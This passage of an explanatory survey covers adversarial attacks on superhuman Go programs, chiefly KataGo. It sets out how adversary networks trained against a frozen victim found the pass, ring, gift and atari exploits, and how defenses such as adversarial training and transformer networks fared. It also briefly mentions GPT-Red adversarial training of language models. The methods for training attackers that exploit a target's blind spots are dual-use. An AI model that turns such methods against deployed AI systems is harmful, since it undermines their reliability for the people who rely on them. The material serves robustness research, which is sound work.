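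In *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, Riis (2024) trained networks without self-play, using a million perfectly labelled examples. Each position had 20 heaps of up to 15 counters and resulted from an opponent's random move in a balanced position. When given only the current position, a network chose a winning move about 8% of the time, however long it trained. Adding the previous position to the input raised this to more than 99.9%, because the network then only had to find the heap that had changed and work out how to restore the balance.

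Correct labels fixed most of the mistakes in Chomp but did little for the network that saw only one position in 20-heap Nim. Showing a network more than one position doesn't help in every game either. Kong and colleagues gave their Chomp program the three most recent positions, and it matched the solver on only 48.3% of moves on the 9×10 board and 46.3% on the 10×11 board. They suggest this is because a Chomp move can change many rows at once, so comparing two positions does not reveal a simple correction.

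### How a mistake gets into the training data

A wrong value can mislead the search and, through it, distort the policy network's targets. It can also corrupt the value network's own targets. If the program rates a lost position as won, it will steer toward that position in its training games. Its opponent is the same program, so it may misjudge the position too and fail to exploit the mistake. If the player who should have lost wins, training labels the position as a win and reinforces the error.

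Kong and colleagues found wrong results of this kind when they graded their self-play games. In Connect Four, plain AlphaZero won from 117 of 814 positions (14.4%) that the solver classified as lost for the player to move. In Chomp, the rate was 3.1% on the smaller board and 4.3% on the larger one. Training on the solver's answers did not reliably reduce the rate, which rose to 17.4% in Connect Four and 14.0% on the smaller Chomp board but fell to zero on the larger one.

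*Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhou and Riis, 2023) measured how many wrong labels a network can tolerate. The network had to learn to tell whether a string of symbols contained an odd or even number of 1s. To imitate self-play, Zhou and Riis started with some wrong labels and reduced their share as the network became more accurate. With strings of 20 symbols, the network learned the rule even when 45% of the labels were wrong at the start. With 100 symbols, anything above 5% could prevent it from learning. The experiment had no game or search, so these thresholds may not apply to a full AlphaZero program. Zhou and Riis also note that wrong labels are usually not a serious problem in self-play, because later games correct them, and that early noise may help the program explore.

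The Nim and Chomp programs were small, so their failures might not carry over to programs with far more training. Zhou and Riis therefore tested Leela Chess Zero on a few positions where the right move was certain. They chose the positions as illustrations, so the results don't show how often Leela fails. In one position, built to imitate Nim, the policy network assigned 50.4% probability to a losing pawn move, but the value network identified the winning move and the search switched to it after a few visits. In another, from a real game against Stockfish, Leela could have forced checkmate in five moves. The policy network assigned the first of those moves 16.5%, its second-highest probability, and the search had still not found the checkmate after more than a million visits.

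## Programs trained to beat superhuman Go systems

Zhou and Riis chose Leela's test positions by hand, knowing what kind of mistake they were looking for. In Go, researchers have found serious mistakes without knowing in advance where they would be. One team edited positions from real games until a strong program blundered. Two other teams each trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed opponent, the victim.

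### Adding stones that should not matter

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, took positions from finished games and added one or two meaningless stones. They called a stone meaningless if it changed the chance of winning by about as much as a pass would. A stone placed inside settled territory usually meets this definition. The best move stays the same, so a good program should still find it.

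KataGo, searching with 800 visits, evaluated the moves. The program under test failed if it chose a good move in the original position but, after stones were added, chose one that cut its chance of winning by at least 50 percentage points. The extra stones might also cause errors in KataGo's evaluation, so Lan and colleagues made its search include the move that had been best in the original position.

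In one position from an AlphaGo Zero game, Black can kill a large group of white stones by playing at E1. When two meaningless stones are added to the position, KataGo with 50 visits plays E11 instead. This saves four black stones but gives up the much larger gain.

Lan and colleagues searched 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games for such positions. They found at least one in every game, both for KataGo's network without search and for KataGo with 25 visits. With 50 visits, they found one in 68% of games. Three amateur players then reviewed 100 examples from across the experiments, and in 90% of them could quickly confirm that the added stones were meaningless. The players recognised all the bad moves by networks without search, but only 70% of those by programs with search, whose mistakes were subtler.

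KataGo's network was vulnerable partly because it receives the most recent moves as well as the board, and it relied heavily on the last move. When Lan and colleagues averaged the network's move probabilities over two different orderings of the moves, the attack's success rate against the network without search fell from 84% to 58% with one added stone, and from 100% to 89% with two.

Wang and colleagues object that these positions are unrealistic because the move history implies that KataGo chose to play a pointless stone. An attacker who could choose KataGo's moves would have easier ways to win. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not steer a real game into the positions they found.

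### Learning to exploit a fixed opponent

To show that a weakness matters in play, an attacker has to reach it through legal moves. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2022), Timbers, Bard and colleagues trained programs to do this against a DeepMind version of AlphaZero. A program's exploitability is how much it would lose to the opponent best prepared to beat it. Nobody can calculate this exactly for Go, but a trained adversary's results give a lower bound. A program that beats one adversary might still lose to a better one.

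The victim no longer learns, so the adversary faces a one-player problem in which the victim's replies are part of the environment. Timbers and colleagues attacked two versions of AlphaZero that used 800 visits per move and differed in how their value networks were trained. One version won about 77% of games against the other, but adversaries beat it more often, winning roughly 40% of their games against it and 20% against the weaker version.

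Timbers and colleagues then trained an adversary in stages, first against AlphaZero with a single visit, then with 10, 50 and so on up to 800 visits. They report that this raised its win rate to around 90%. Wang and colleagues interpret the same results as a 90% win rate against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 visits. They estimate that this AlphaZero, at 800 visits, was between the level of the world's top 300 players and slightly superhuman, so it is unclear whether the attack beat a superhuman program.

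### How Wang and colleagues trained their adversaries

Wang and colleagues used a similar method on KataGo, whose playing strength is easier to establish. They attacked a frozen copy of the strongest KataGo network that had a reliable rating at the time. The adversary could run that network on any position but could not read its weights. During a game it could only place stones or pass.

The adversary played its training games against the victim and trained only on its own turns, because training on the victim's turns would have taught it to imitate KataGo. Otherwise, its training was much like KataGo's.

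Wang and colleagues made a bigger change to the search. An ordinary AlphaZero-style search uses the same network to choose moves for both sides. This makes it poor at finding traps, because the simulated opponent would avoid any trap that the network can detect. They therefore used the adversary's network and the usual selection rule on the adversary's turns, but drew the victim's replies from the victim's own policy network.

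This predicts the victim's behaviour correctly if the victim plays without search, but only approximately if it searches, because the search may lead to a different move from the policy network's. Wang and colleagues also built an exact version that runs the victim's full search at each of the victim's turns in the tree. For an adversary making 600 visits against a victim making 4,096, that would take about 2.5 million victim visits to choose a single move. They used the first version, which takes less compute, for training and most tests.

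The adversary's network was small, with 6 blocks of layers compared with the victim's 40, and needed about 1/48 as much computation per evaluation. It started from random weights, which Wang and colleagues hoped would make it more likely to find weaknesses in KataGo than to become a better version of it. But a random player loses almost every game against a strong opponent, so it learns almost nothing from the results alone.

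It helped with this that the adversary's network had KataGo's extra outputs, such as ownership, which gave it something to learn from even in a lost game. It also helped that the opponents became stronger gradually. KataGo's developers publish snapshots from throughout its training, and the adversary began against an early one. It moved on to a later snapshot whenever it was winning more than half its games. In the longer of the two main training runs, it then faced the strongest network with more and more search.

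### The pass attack

The first adversary trained only against victims that did not use search. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%) against the strongest network, after 20.4 days of training on a single V100 graphics processor. KataGo's training had used the equivalent of at least 15,881 such days, so the attack used at most 0.13% as much computation.

The adversary claims one corner and leaves some stones scattered across the rest of the board, where KataGo is far stronger. A human would consider those stones dead and KataGo the easy winner. But under Tromp–Taylor rules they count as alive, so KataGo scores nothing for the empty points around them. KataGo passes anyway, the adversary passes too, and the game ends with the adversary ahead. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times, by an average of about 86 points, while predicting a win by about 135.

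Lan and colleagues argue that this is an unrealistic way to judge a game, and that KataGo would have won under normal human scoring. Wang and colleagues reply that they had set KataGo to play by these rules, which were also the most common ones in its training. They had turned off the optional features that make it pass earlier for the convenience of human opponents. KataGo did lose the game it was playing, but its mistake was about when to pass rather than which stones could survive.

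A little search prevented most of these losses. Against KataGo with 8 visits, the adversary won 88% of games when its search used the exact model of the victim, and 15% when it used the model that needed less compute. At 16 visits, the adversary won 8% with the exact model, and by 32 visits the attack no longer worked.

Wang and colleagues also stopped the attack with a hand-written rule. It forbids KataGo from passing unless its only legal moves are inside territory it would keep even if it never played another stone. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games. The rule barely weakened KataGo in normal play, since the restricted version won 456 of 1,000 games against the unrestricted one when neither used search.

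But the rule introduced a new weakness. In a position called a seki, opposing groups share their last liberties, and whichever player moves there first loses stones. The right move is often to pass, which the rule forbids. Another adversary learned to set up these positions and win from them, though it lost when KataGo played without the rule.

### The cyclic attack

With the passing rule in place, Wang and colleagues repeated the training from the start. The new adversary won by capturing a large ring-shaped group that KataGo could easily have saved. An expert player on the team, Kellin Pelrine, analysed a typical game in which the adversary played White and KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move:

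1. White opens badly. Before move 10, KataGo already estimates its own chance of winning at more than 90%.
2. At move 20, White starts a small group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards, the group is soon dead. Elsewhere, White mostly plays close to the edges and lets Black dominate the centre.
3. Black's stones surround the small group. They connect with one another all the way round and form a ring, with the dead white stones inside.
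4. From move 74, White begins to surround the ring from the outside. This takes more than 100 moves. Black is so strong in the area that KataGo often leaves White's moves unanswered.
5. The ring now has white stones on both sides. To survive, it has to make two eyes, connect to a safe black group, or capture some of the white stones before its own liberties run out. Black has simple ways to do this until White's move 189, but KataGo plays elsewhere.
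6. After move 189, the ring cannot escape. White eventually fills its last liberty and removes the entire group, which decides the game.

Pelrine thought that even someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found one of the saving moves.

About 40% of the way through training, the adversary was using a different strategy to beat KataGo playing without search. It let KataGo build a huge group with few liberties and placed many single stones around it that KataGo could capture. KataGo would often fill one of the group's last two liberties to keep its stones connected, and the adversary would then capture the whole group. This almost never worked against a victim with 4,096 visits. About halfway through training, the adversary switched mainly to rings. It began to beat victims that used long searches only near the end, when it had learned to set traps that took more moves to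 close.

### Results against longer searches

The adversary used 600 visits per move in all of these games:

| KataGo's visits per move | Passing rule | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | On | 1,048 | 100% |
| No search | Off | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | On | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Off | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Off | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Off | 50 | 72% |

KataGo played at a superhuman level in every row with search. The attack also succeeded without the passing rule, so it does not depend on a side effect of that rule.

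More search did help KataGo, but ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer, which is impractical. The last two rows are also less certain than the others. Each is based on 50 games, so the difference between 82% and 72% could be chance. Wang and colleagues also ran many parts of these searches in parallel to finish the games in a reasonable time, which makes a search somewhat weaker than one with the same number of visits made one after another.

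Giving the adversary more than 600 visits did not raise its win rate. Its advantage therefore seems to come from having learned which mistakes KataGo will make, not from deeper search.

Training this adversary took about 2,223 V100 days, which is 14% of the computation used to train KataGo but far more than was used for the pass attack. The adversary played fewer than 2% as many games as KataGo did in training, but each game took a lot of computation because the victim searched at length. An earlier snapshot, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation, already won 94% of its games at 4,096 visits.

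Pelrine also examined ten games that the adversary lost. In all of them, it had formed a ring or come within one stone of forming one. In four, it could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn but didn't. Sometimes this was because its search predicted that KataGo would not defend, but KataGo's own search then found the defence. In the other six, KataGo captured some of the surrounding stones or connected the ring to another group. Most of those moves were also natural ways to finish a won game, so they don't show that KataGo had detected the danger.

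### Losing to beginners

The cyclic adversary plays like a beginner, even though it wins 97.3% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. By the standard Elo formula, that win rate would put it about 620 points above KataGo at that setting, and much further above any human. But a member of the team who was new to Go beat it by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 points as White, and beat the pass adversary even more easily. Wang and colleagues also let the public play against the cyclic adversary on the KGS server for a month. After more than 2,300 games, it had a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level.

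The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and novices beat the adversary. These results are non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors. Wang and colleagues treated this as evidence that they had found an exploit. An adversary that was simply better at Go than KataGo would have beaten the novices too.

Self-play can fall into cycles of this kind early in training, but other researchers had argued that such cycles become rarer in games like Go as players improve. The cyclic attack is a large exception near the highest level of play.

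The adversary may have been at a disadvantage against people, because its search still predicted their replies with KataGo's network. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human play would have helped much, since the attack does not work equally well even on all versions of KataGo and was much less successful against a very early snapshot. While studying the training run, Pelrine noticed that this weaker network made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group under attack.

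### Other programs and human attackers

Wang and colleagues also tested the cyclic adversary on two programs it had never trained against. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero with up to 40,000 visits per move, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo with 80,000. These rates are low, but the best humans almost never beat either program at such settings. The adversary also still predicted its opponents' moves as if they were KataGo, so its predictions were often wrong.

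The adversary's strategy is simple enough for people to learn. Pelrine studied its games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team and the strongest program on KGS at the time. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move.

In his game against KataGo, he had the inner group in place by move 36 and had surrounded the ring by move 122. KataGo resigned at move 210, when its stones could no longer escape. Throughout, he also had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

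Pelrine then gave JBXKata005 a head start of three, five and finally nine stones, and still won every game. With nine extra stones, a human professional would be practically certain to beat any opponent, human or machine. Other players have since used the attack successfully against the strong programs KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. This suggests that the weakness lies in a general type of position rather than in an exact sequence of moves or one network's weights.

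In ordinary play, even the best human needs a head start against KataGo. Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, received a two-stone handicap when he played it in a three-game match in Seoul in July 2026. He lost the first game and won the next two, the last by 11.5 points, according to Kwon's *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (2026) in the South Korean daily *Segye Ilbo*. The newspaper's report on the second game, Cheon's *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다* (2026), describes him as the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, even with a handicap.

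The time limits also favoured Shin. According to *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha, he had five hours for the final game, plus 30 seconds per move after that, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. His two-stone handicap gave him an estimated 99% chance of winning at the start, and he protected that lead by securing territory and avoiding large fights. Many observers had still expected him to lose the match, because KataGo had dominated earlier two-stone games against professionals.

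Shin won two of three games against KataGo after receiving two stones, whereas Pelrine, a weaker player, won after giving KataGo nine. The comparison is loose because Shin faced a later version of KataGo that had trained on some ring positions.

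## Attempts to remove the blind spot

KataGo's developers began training it on ring positions in December 2022. They started 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack, so that its networks could learn what happens to these rings. As Go players online found other versions of the attack, the developers added those too, and the share of games rose to a few tenths of a percent.

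This worked well against the adversary that had inspired it. According to the research team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, a KataGo network from May 2023 playing without search won 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1%) against that adversary, while the undefended network had lost every test game. But Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the newer network, and the retrained adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

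Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether more of this training, or either of two other defenses, would solve the problem. Most of the team had also worked on the original attack, and they reused its method, usually starting from an existing adversary instead of random weights.

### Adding known attacks to KataGo's training

By December 2023, KataGo had trained with ring positions for a year, and the original adversary no longer won any games, but Tseng and colleagues found two new ways to beat KataGo.

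One was the gift attack, which does not use a ring. The adversary sets up a position where KataGo needlessly offers it two stones. After the adversary captures them, KataGo needs to capture one stone back, but that would recreate an earlier board position, which the superko rule forbids to prevent endless repetition. One of the adversary's dead groups therefore comes back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a map of the moves the rule forbids. The gift would not have helped KataGo even without the rule.

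The gift adversary won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, well above the 64 or so at which this network becomes superhuman. The adversary's win rate fell sharply above about 1,024 visits. Pelrine reproduced the attack himself against KataGo with one visit but failed at 256 and 512. The gift loses KataGo the game within a small, fixed number of moves, so a somewhat longer search can detect the danger. In a cyclic attack, by contrast, the decisive mistake can come almost any number of moves before the capture.

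The other adversary still used rings. It won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. Its rings nearly always had the same shape inside, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's training had left fewer weaknesses to exploit. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat KataGo at 512 visits with this attack.

In February 2024, David Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the gift adversary's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to 0% (measured over 200 games), and the ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%.

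Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary against the May 2024 network. The adversary learned to make larger, oblong rings and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. It was still improving when they stopped training because games against longer searches took too much compute. This attack was easier for a person to copy, and Pelrine used it to beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

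### Nine rounds of attack and defense

Adding positions by hand works only after someone has discovered an attack. Tseng and colleagues therefore tried to automate the whole process, starting from the undefended KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary.

In each of nine rounds, they first trained the victim until it stopped improving against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved victim. Games against the adversary made up 18% of the victim's training games. The other 82% were ordinary self-play, so that the victim would not forget how to play normal Go.

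At 256 visits, each victim soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it was training on, although most still lost occasionally. The final victim could also beat the adversaries from all earlier rounds, probably because its training data still included games against them.

It did much worse against the ninth adversary, which had trained against it. That adversary won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, even though it had never trained against more than 512 visits.

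A real attacker would not have access to the victims from the intermediate rounds, so Tseng and colleagues trained two more adversaries against only the final victim. One started from an early version of the original adversary, saved before it had learned to use rings, and still learned a ring attack.

This adversary is named after *atari*, the Go term for stones that the opponent can capture on the next move. It leaves many of its own stones in atari while the victim builds a long ring. Parts of the ring are held together by bamboo joints, a normally reliable shape made of two pairs of stones with a gap between them. If the opponent plays on one point in the gap, the owner can play on the other and keep the pairs connected. Finally, the adversary threatens to cut one of these joints. The victim connects it, which uses up a liberty the ring needed, and the adversary captures the ring on its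 next move. The victim could have saved the ring by capturing one of the stones in atari.

The atari adversary won 81% of games when the victim used 512 visits but 4% when it used 4,096. The other new adversary, which begins each game by passing several times, won 91% and 5% at the same two settings. The nine rounds therefore seem to have made the victim harder to attack when it searches for longer.

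But a 4% win rate could also mean that the adversary had not trained enough, since the original cyclic adversary began to beat long searches only near the end of its training. The ninth adversary's wins at 65,536 visits show that the final victim still had weaknesses that search did not fix.

The training made the victim somewhat weaker at normal Go. It lost 66% of its games against the KataGo network it had started from when both used 4,096 visits, but it was still far stronger than any human.

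### Why finding attacks cost 18 times as much

Over the nine rounds, training the victims took 282 V100 days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much, mostly because the adversaries trained for 14 times as many steps. Each of their steps also used about 1.3 times as much compute on average.

The victim had the easier task because its opponent kept repeating the same basic strategy. The victim was already superhuman at everything else and only had to learn the right responses. In the first round, its results levelled off after about 14 V100 GPU-days.

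The adversary had to find a new winning strategy. In the fourth round, it won only 3% of its games against the new victim at 64 visits and did not seem to be improving. Tseng and colleagues had to reduce the victim to four visits, let the adversary learn to win, and then increase the visits again. Each increase made the training games use more compute.

Some of the compute went to trial and error. Tseng and colleagues estimate that they could have used 420 fewer V100 days in the fourth round by starting with those easier games. In rounds 5, 6 and 8, the adversaries never progressed beyond victims with 32 visits, so the next victims had only a weak attack to learn from.

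Training against a known attack takes little compute, but this is limited reassurance because the defender must also spend compute finding attacks to train against. An attacker needs to find only one that the defender missed. If finding attacks took less compute, the defender could train on hundreds of variations instead of nine.

### Changing the network

The cyclic attack works against several Go programs. Those that Tseng and colleagues listed all used convolutional networks, although for two closed-source programs this is only probable. Each convolutional layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points, so information takes several layers to cross the board. This might make a large ring unusually hard to recognise.

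In the discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a member of the research team reported that widening the area each layer covers had not helped. But the network tested had trained on KataGo's old self-play games, which may have affected the result.

Tseng and colleagues tested the idea more directly with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board within a single layer. They trained it from scratch on self-play games alone. They estimate that it played at about the level of the best humans with 32,768 visits and slightly above that level with 65,536. A faster version, which ran many parts of the search in parallel, won two of three games against professionals.

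The original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits, although it had never played a transformer before. After further training against the transformer, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer with a ring, and found this easier than copying any of the other attacks.

One example suggests that the size of the board is not the main problem. On a small 11-by-11 board, Tseng and colleagues set up a ring position that Black was winning. With 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning on average. When they changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%, which was about right. More search fixed the error in this position. With 2,048 visits, the transformer's estimate for the intact ring fell to 6.5%.

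The transformer became vulnerable early in training and stayed vulnerable as it got stronger. A small convolutional network trained in the same way showed the same pattern. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause, although they leave open whether a transformer much deeper than their 16-layer one would do better.

*ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network and reported more encouraging results, but in an easier test. It compared this network with a purely convolutional one that had the same number of blocks. Both had learned from a million games between strong human players. Each network used tree search to play 720 games against the original cyclic adversary, starting from 24 positions that already contained a ring.

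The adversary won 70.4% of games against the convolutional network and 23.9% against the mixed one. The mixed network was also better at predicting who would own points on the board at the end of the game, with an average squared error of 1.07, compared with 2.58 for the convolutional network. On this scale, +1 means Black and −1 means White, so the mixed network's predictions were less confidently wrong but still no better than always predicting 0 (undecided), which would give an error of 1.

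Mixing the layers did not make the program weaker at ordinary Go. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the same work, reports that the mixed program won 60.9% of games against a set of KataGo networks, compared with 53.6% for the convolutional program. Both programs used five seconds per move.

But this adversary had never trained against the mixed network. It also did poorly against the pure transformer until Tseng and colleagues trained it further. The result shows that the mixed design resists an existing attack better, but not that it would resist a new one. It is also unclear how the design would perform after self-play training, because the 19-by-19 networks learned only from human games.

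### How much the defenses helped

The table compares the main attacks. The last column shows the computation used to train each adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, as a share of the computation used to train its victim.

| Victim | Adversary | Adversary's win rate | Share of victim's computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 (undefended) | Original ring | 97% at 4,096 visits | 10% |
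| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% at 512 | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| Victim after nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| Victim after nine rounds | Atari | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| Victim after nine rounds | Passing | 91% at 512; 5% at 4,096 | 9% |
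| Vision transformer | Retrained ring | 78% at 65,536 | 467% |

(The original attack's share is 10% here instead of the 14% given earlier because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's training cost.)

The defenses arguably helped. Training on a known attack almost eliminated it, even when the attack positions appeared in well under 1% of games. No new adversary matched the original's 97% win rate at 4,096 visits. FAR.AI, the nonprofit where several of the researchers worked, says in *Beyond the Board* (2024) that finding the new attacks took more computation than attacking undefended KataGo.

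That last point depends on how one counts the computation. The larger-ring adversary took 3,671 V100 days in total, compared with 2,223 for the original. But it started from an existing adversary, and the additional training took only 293 V100 days. The computation used to train KataGo had also nearly doubled in the meantime, so the adversary's total stayed at about the same fraction of KataGo's.

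The transformer is an exception because its adversary used more computation than it did, mainly because the transformer's own training was so short. The adversary's additional training alone took 409 V100 days, compared with 563 for the transformer. This experiment shows that a different kind of network can have the same weakness, but not that exploiting the weakness takes little computation.

The case against the defenses is stronger, because none of them generalised to new attacks. Tseng and colleagues wanted a program that would not lose through mistakes a player of ordinary skill would avoid, and every defended program failed this test. An amateur facing the ring attacks could usually capture the small group inside the ring before losing the ring. A player can stop the gift attack just by not giving away the two stones.

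The ring attacks from the nine rounds differed in the size and shape of the group inside the ring. A person who knew how to beat one would almost certainly know how to beat them all, but the victims had to learn each variation separately, and learning eight did not prepare the final victim for the ninth.

### KataGo since May 2024

There appear to be no published adversarial tests of KataGo networks released after May 2024. Tseng and colleagues did not test the larger type of network that KataGo introduced that month, because their attack software would have needed substantial changes to support it.

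KataGo has improved considerably since then. The project announced two strong new networks on its training website in March and April 2026 and began using the larger one for self-play. That summer, it also released transformer networks. The Go analysis service AI Sensei reported in its announcement *Transformers are here* that these networks misread complicated fights less often.

These changes might make KataGo less vulnerable, but greater strength is not evidence that they do. The May 2024 network was stronger than its predecessors and still lost to a new ring attack. Tseng and colleagues' transformer was also vulnerable. Shin Jin-seo won his handicap match in July 2026 by playing solid, ordinary Go, so that result does not show whether the changes worked either.

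### More varied opponents

Tseng and colleagues suggest two main ways to improve on their defenses. One is to find attacks more efficiently, so that a program can train against many more of them. The other is to change self-play, for example by training against a varied population of opponents instead of copies of the current program. They also suggest letting a program continue to learn while someone is trying to attack it.

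OpenAI researchers have had more success training language models against varied opponents. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (July 2026) reported training an attacking model and a diverse group of defending models against one another. They then used the attacker's output to train GPT-5.6, which became more resistant to kinds of attack left out of its training. It withstood more than half of the attacks of each such kind, and up to 89% in some.

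This is better generalisation than any of the Go defenses achieved, but the tests were different. The attacker had trained against models up to GPT-5.5, whereas the Go defenses failed when a new adversary trained against the finished program. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved".

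## Why self-play and search left the blind spot in place

When KataGo loses a ring, its network may have made a mistake that the search would avoid. This is a copying error, and more faithful training could remove it. If the search makes the same mistake, it is a search error, and a network that copied the search more closely would repeat it. Researchers can tell the two apart by giving KataGo more visits and checking whether the mistake disappears.

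KataGo's full searches, which produced the network's training targets, used 1,500 visits in the later part of training for the network that Wang and colleagues attacked, according to a message from David Wu that they quote. If a mistake disappears well below 1,500 visits, the network could have avoided it by imitating those searches more closely, but if it survives at 1,500, the training targets would have contained it too.

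### Applying the test to the attacks

The pass attack stops working by 32 visits, which suggests an error in copying search into the policy network. Search scores finished games by the rules, so looking two passes ahead is enough to reveal the loss.

Without search, KataGo's network has to predict the result, and it did so very badly. In the sample of 250 games, it put its chance of winning above 99.5% after its final move, and its score prediction was typically wrong by more than 220 points. The adversary's much smaller network was typically wrong by about 2 points near the end of the same games, so the prediction was well within a network's abilities. Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo failed because these games looked so different from its self-play games, which is the kind of failure that DAgger addresses.

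The diagnosis is not certain, because the pass adversary trained only against victims without search. The cyclic adversary also failed against victims using long searches until late in its training, after it had practised against them. More training might have made the pass attack harder to stop too, although giving the existing adversary more visits did not help it against a victim using 8 visits.

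The cyclic attack still won most games when KataGo used ten million visits. But win rates are an imperfect test, because more search makes KataGo harder for the adversary to predict and might lead it to build fewer rings without judging them any better. Pelrine therefore selected ten positions, each KataGo's last chance to win a game it had lost with 1,600 visits. KataGo preferred a winning move in two of them with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000, and eight with 500,000.

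Those games came from an early version of the adversary, which had trained against at most 256 visits. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games in which the final version had beaten KataGo at a million visits, and gave KataGo a billion visits on each. It chose a losing move in all five. A network that perfectly copied its 1,500-visit teacher, or even the billion-visit search, would almost certainly lose these rings as well.

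The gift attack falls between the two. It quickly became less effective once the victim searched with more than about 1,024 visits. Tseng and colleagues report that KataGo's full training searches used 2,000 visits by the time the victim network was trained. Those searches would probably have avoided many of these losses.

### What KataGo predicts while it is losing

In most games that KataGo loses to the cyclic adversary, it puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game. Then the estimate collapses, often just one move before the adversary captures the ring. Averaged over such games, the predictions of KataGo with 4,096 visits stay much less accurate than in self-play until about 40 or 50 moves before the end. (Play often continues long after the capture.)

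The collapse is not always a single drop. In one randomly chosen game, the estimate swung back and forth between moves 248 and 272, during a ko fight, in which the players take turns recapturing a single stone. The adversary's estimates changed more slowly and were less confident throughout.

The high estimates also affect KataGo's choice of move. If every move appears to win, KataGo rates a move that saves the ring almost no higher than one that gains a point elsewhere.

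### A search that depends on the network it should correct

Extra visits correct a wrong value only if they reach positions that the network evaluates correctly. In a ring position, the network may keep returning a value near +1 until the ring is about to be captured. Lines where KataGo defends then look as good as lines where it doesn't, so the prior largely determines which ones get the visits.

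The search also uses the network to choose the opponent's replies. If the network rates the ring as safe, attacking it looks like a wasted move, so the search spends few visits on the moves that would expose the problem.

If this account is right, a trap should be harder to detect when more moves separate the decisive mistake from the capture. Pelrine measured this distance in two samples of 25 games. It averaged 6.4 moves in the early adversary's wins against KataGo running a short search, and 8.4 in the final adversary's wins against KataGo running ten million visits. The adversary had probably learned to favour traps that take more moves to complete.

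If a search spread a billion visits evenly over 200 legal moves at every turn, it would reach less than four moves ahead. To reach eight, it has to concentrate on the right moves, and it relies on the network to identify them.

This is good evidence about why the error persists during a game, but it does not explain how the network acquired the error, since a wrong value would mislead the search in the same way whatever its source.

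### Rare positions and shared mistakes

Self-play corrects a wrong value only if the program reaches the relevant positions and the results reveal the mistake. Large rings seldom appear. In the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 explainer of the attack, Wu guesses that large rings not already safe for another reason occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. He adds that a notable case comes up only once every few years in top professional play.

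KataGo had trained on about 57 million games, so even if a ring appeared in only one game in 10,000, its training data would have included more than 5,000 examples. But training minimises the average error, and a rule that works in the other 9,999 games already keeps that average low. A more complicated rule that also handles rings would barely reduce it.

Self-play can also hide the error when a ring does appear, as it sometimes hid mistakes in Connect Four and Chomp. If both players evaluate a ring as safe, the opponent doesn't attack it, so it survives and the result seems to confirm the mistake.

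The first months of KataGo's training on ring positions suggest that self-play's tendency to confirm the network's error was not the main obstacle in Go. Within two months, the network's predictions had changed dramatically in many of these positions, which would not have happened if self-play had always confirmed the error. The training did have help, because Wu spent hours adding contrasting examples, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties, and some positions came with a hint about which move to consider.

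A shortage of examples cannot fully explain the blind spot either, because KataGo and the victim from the nine rounds of attack and defense both kept losing to new kinds of ring after training on many others.

### A rule that fails on rings

Wu has proposed that the network might instead have learned to count a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. He compares its convolutional layers, which pass information from neighbour to neighbour, to a game of telephone. Each stone could add its own liberties to the number it receives from one neighbour and pass the total to the next. If a stone receives a count of three from the east and has one liberty of its own, it passes four to the west.

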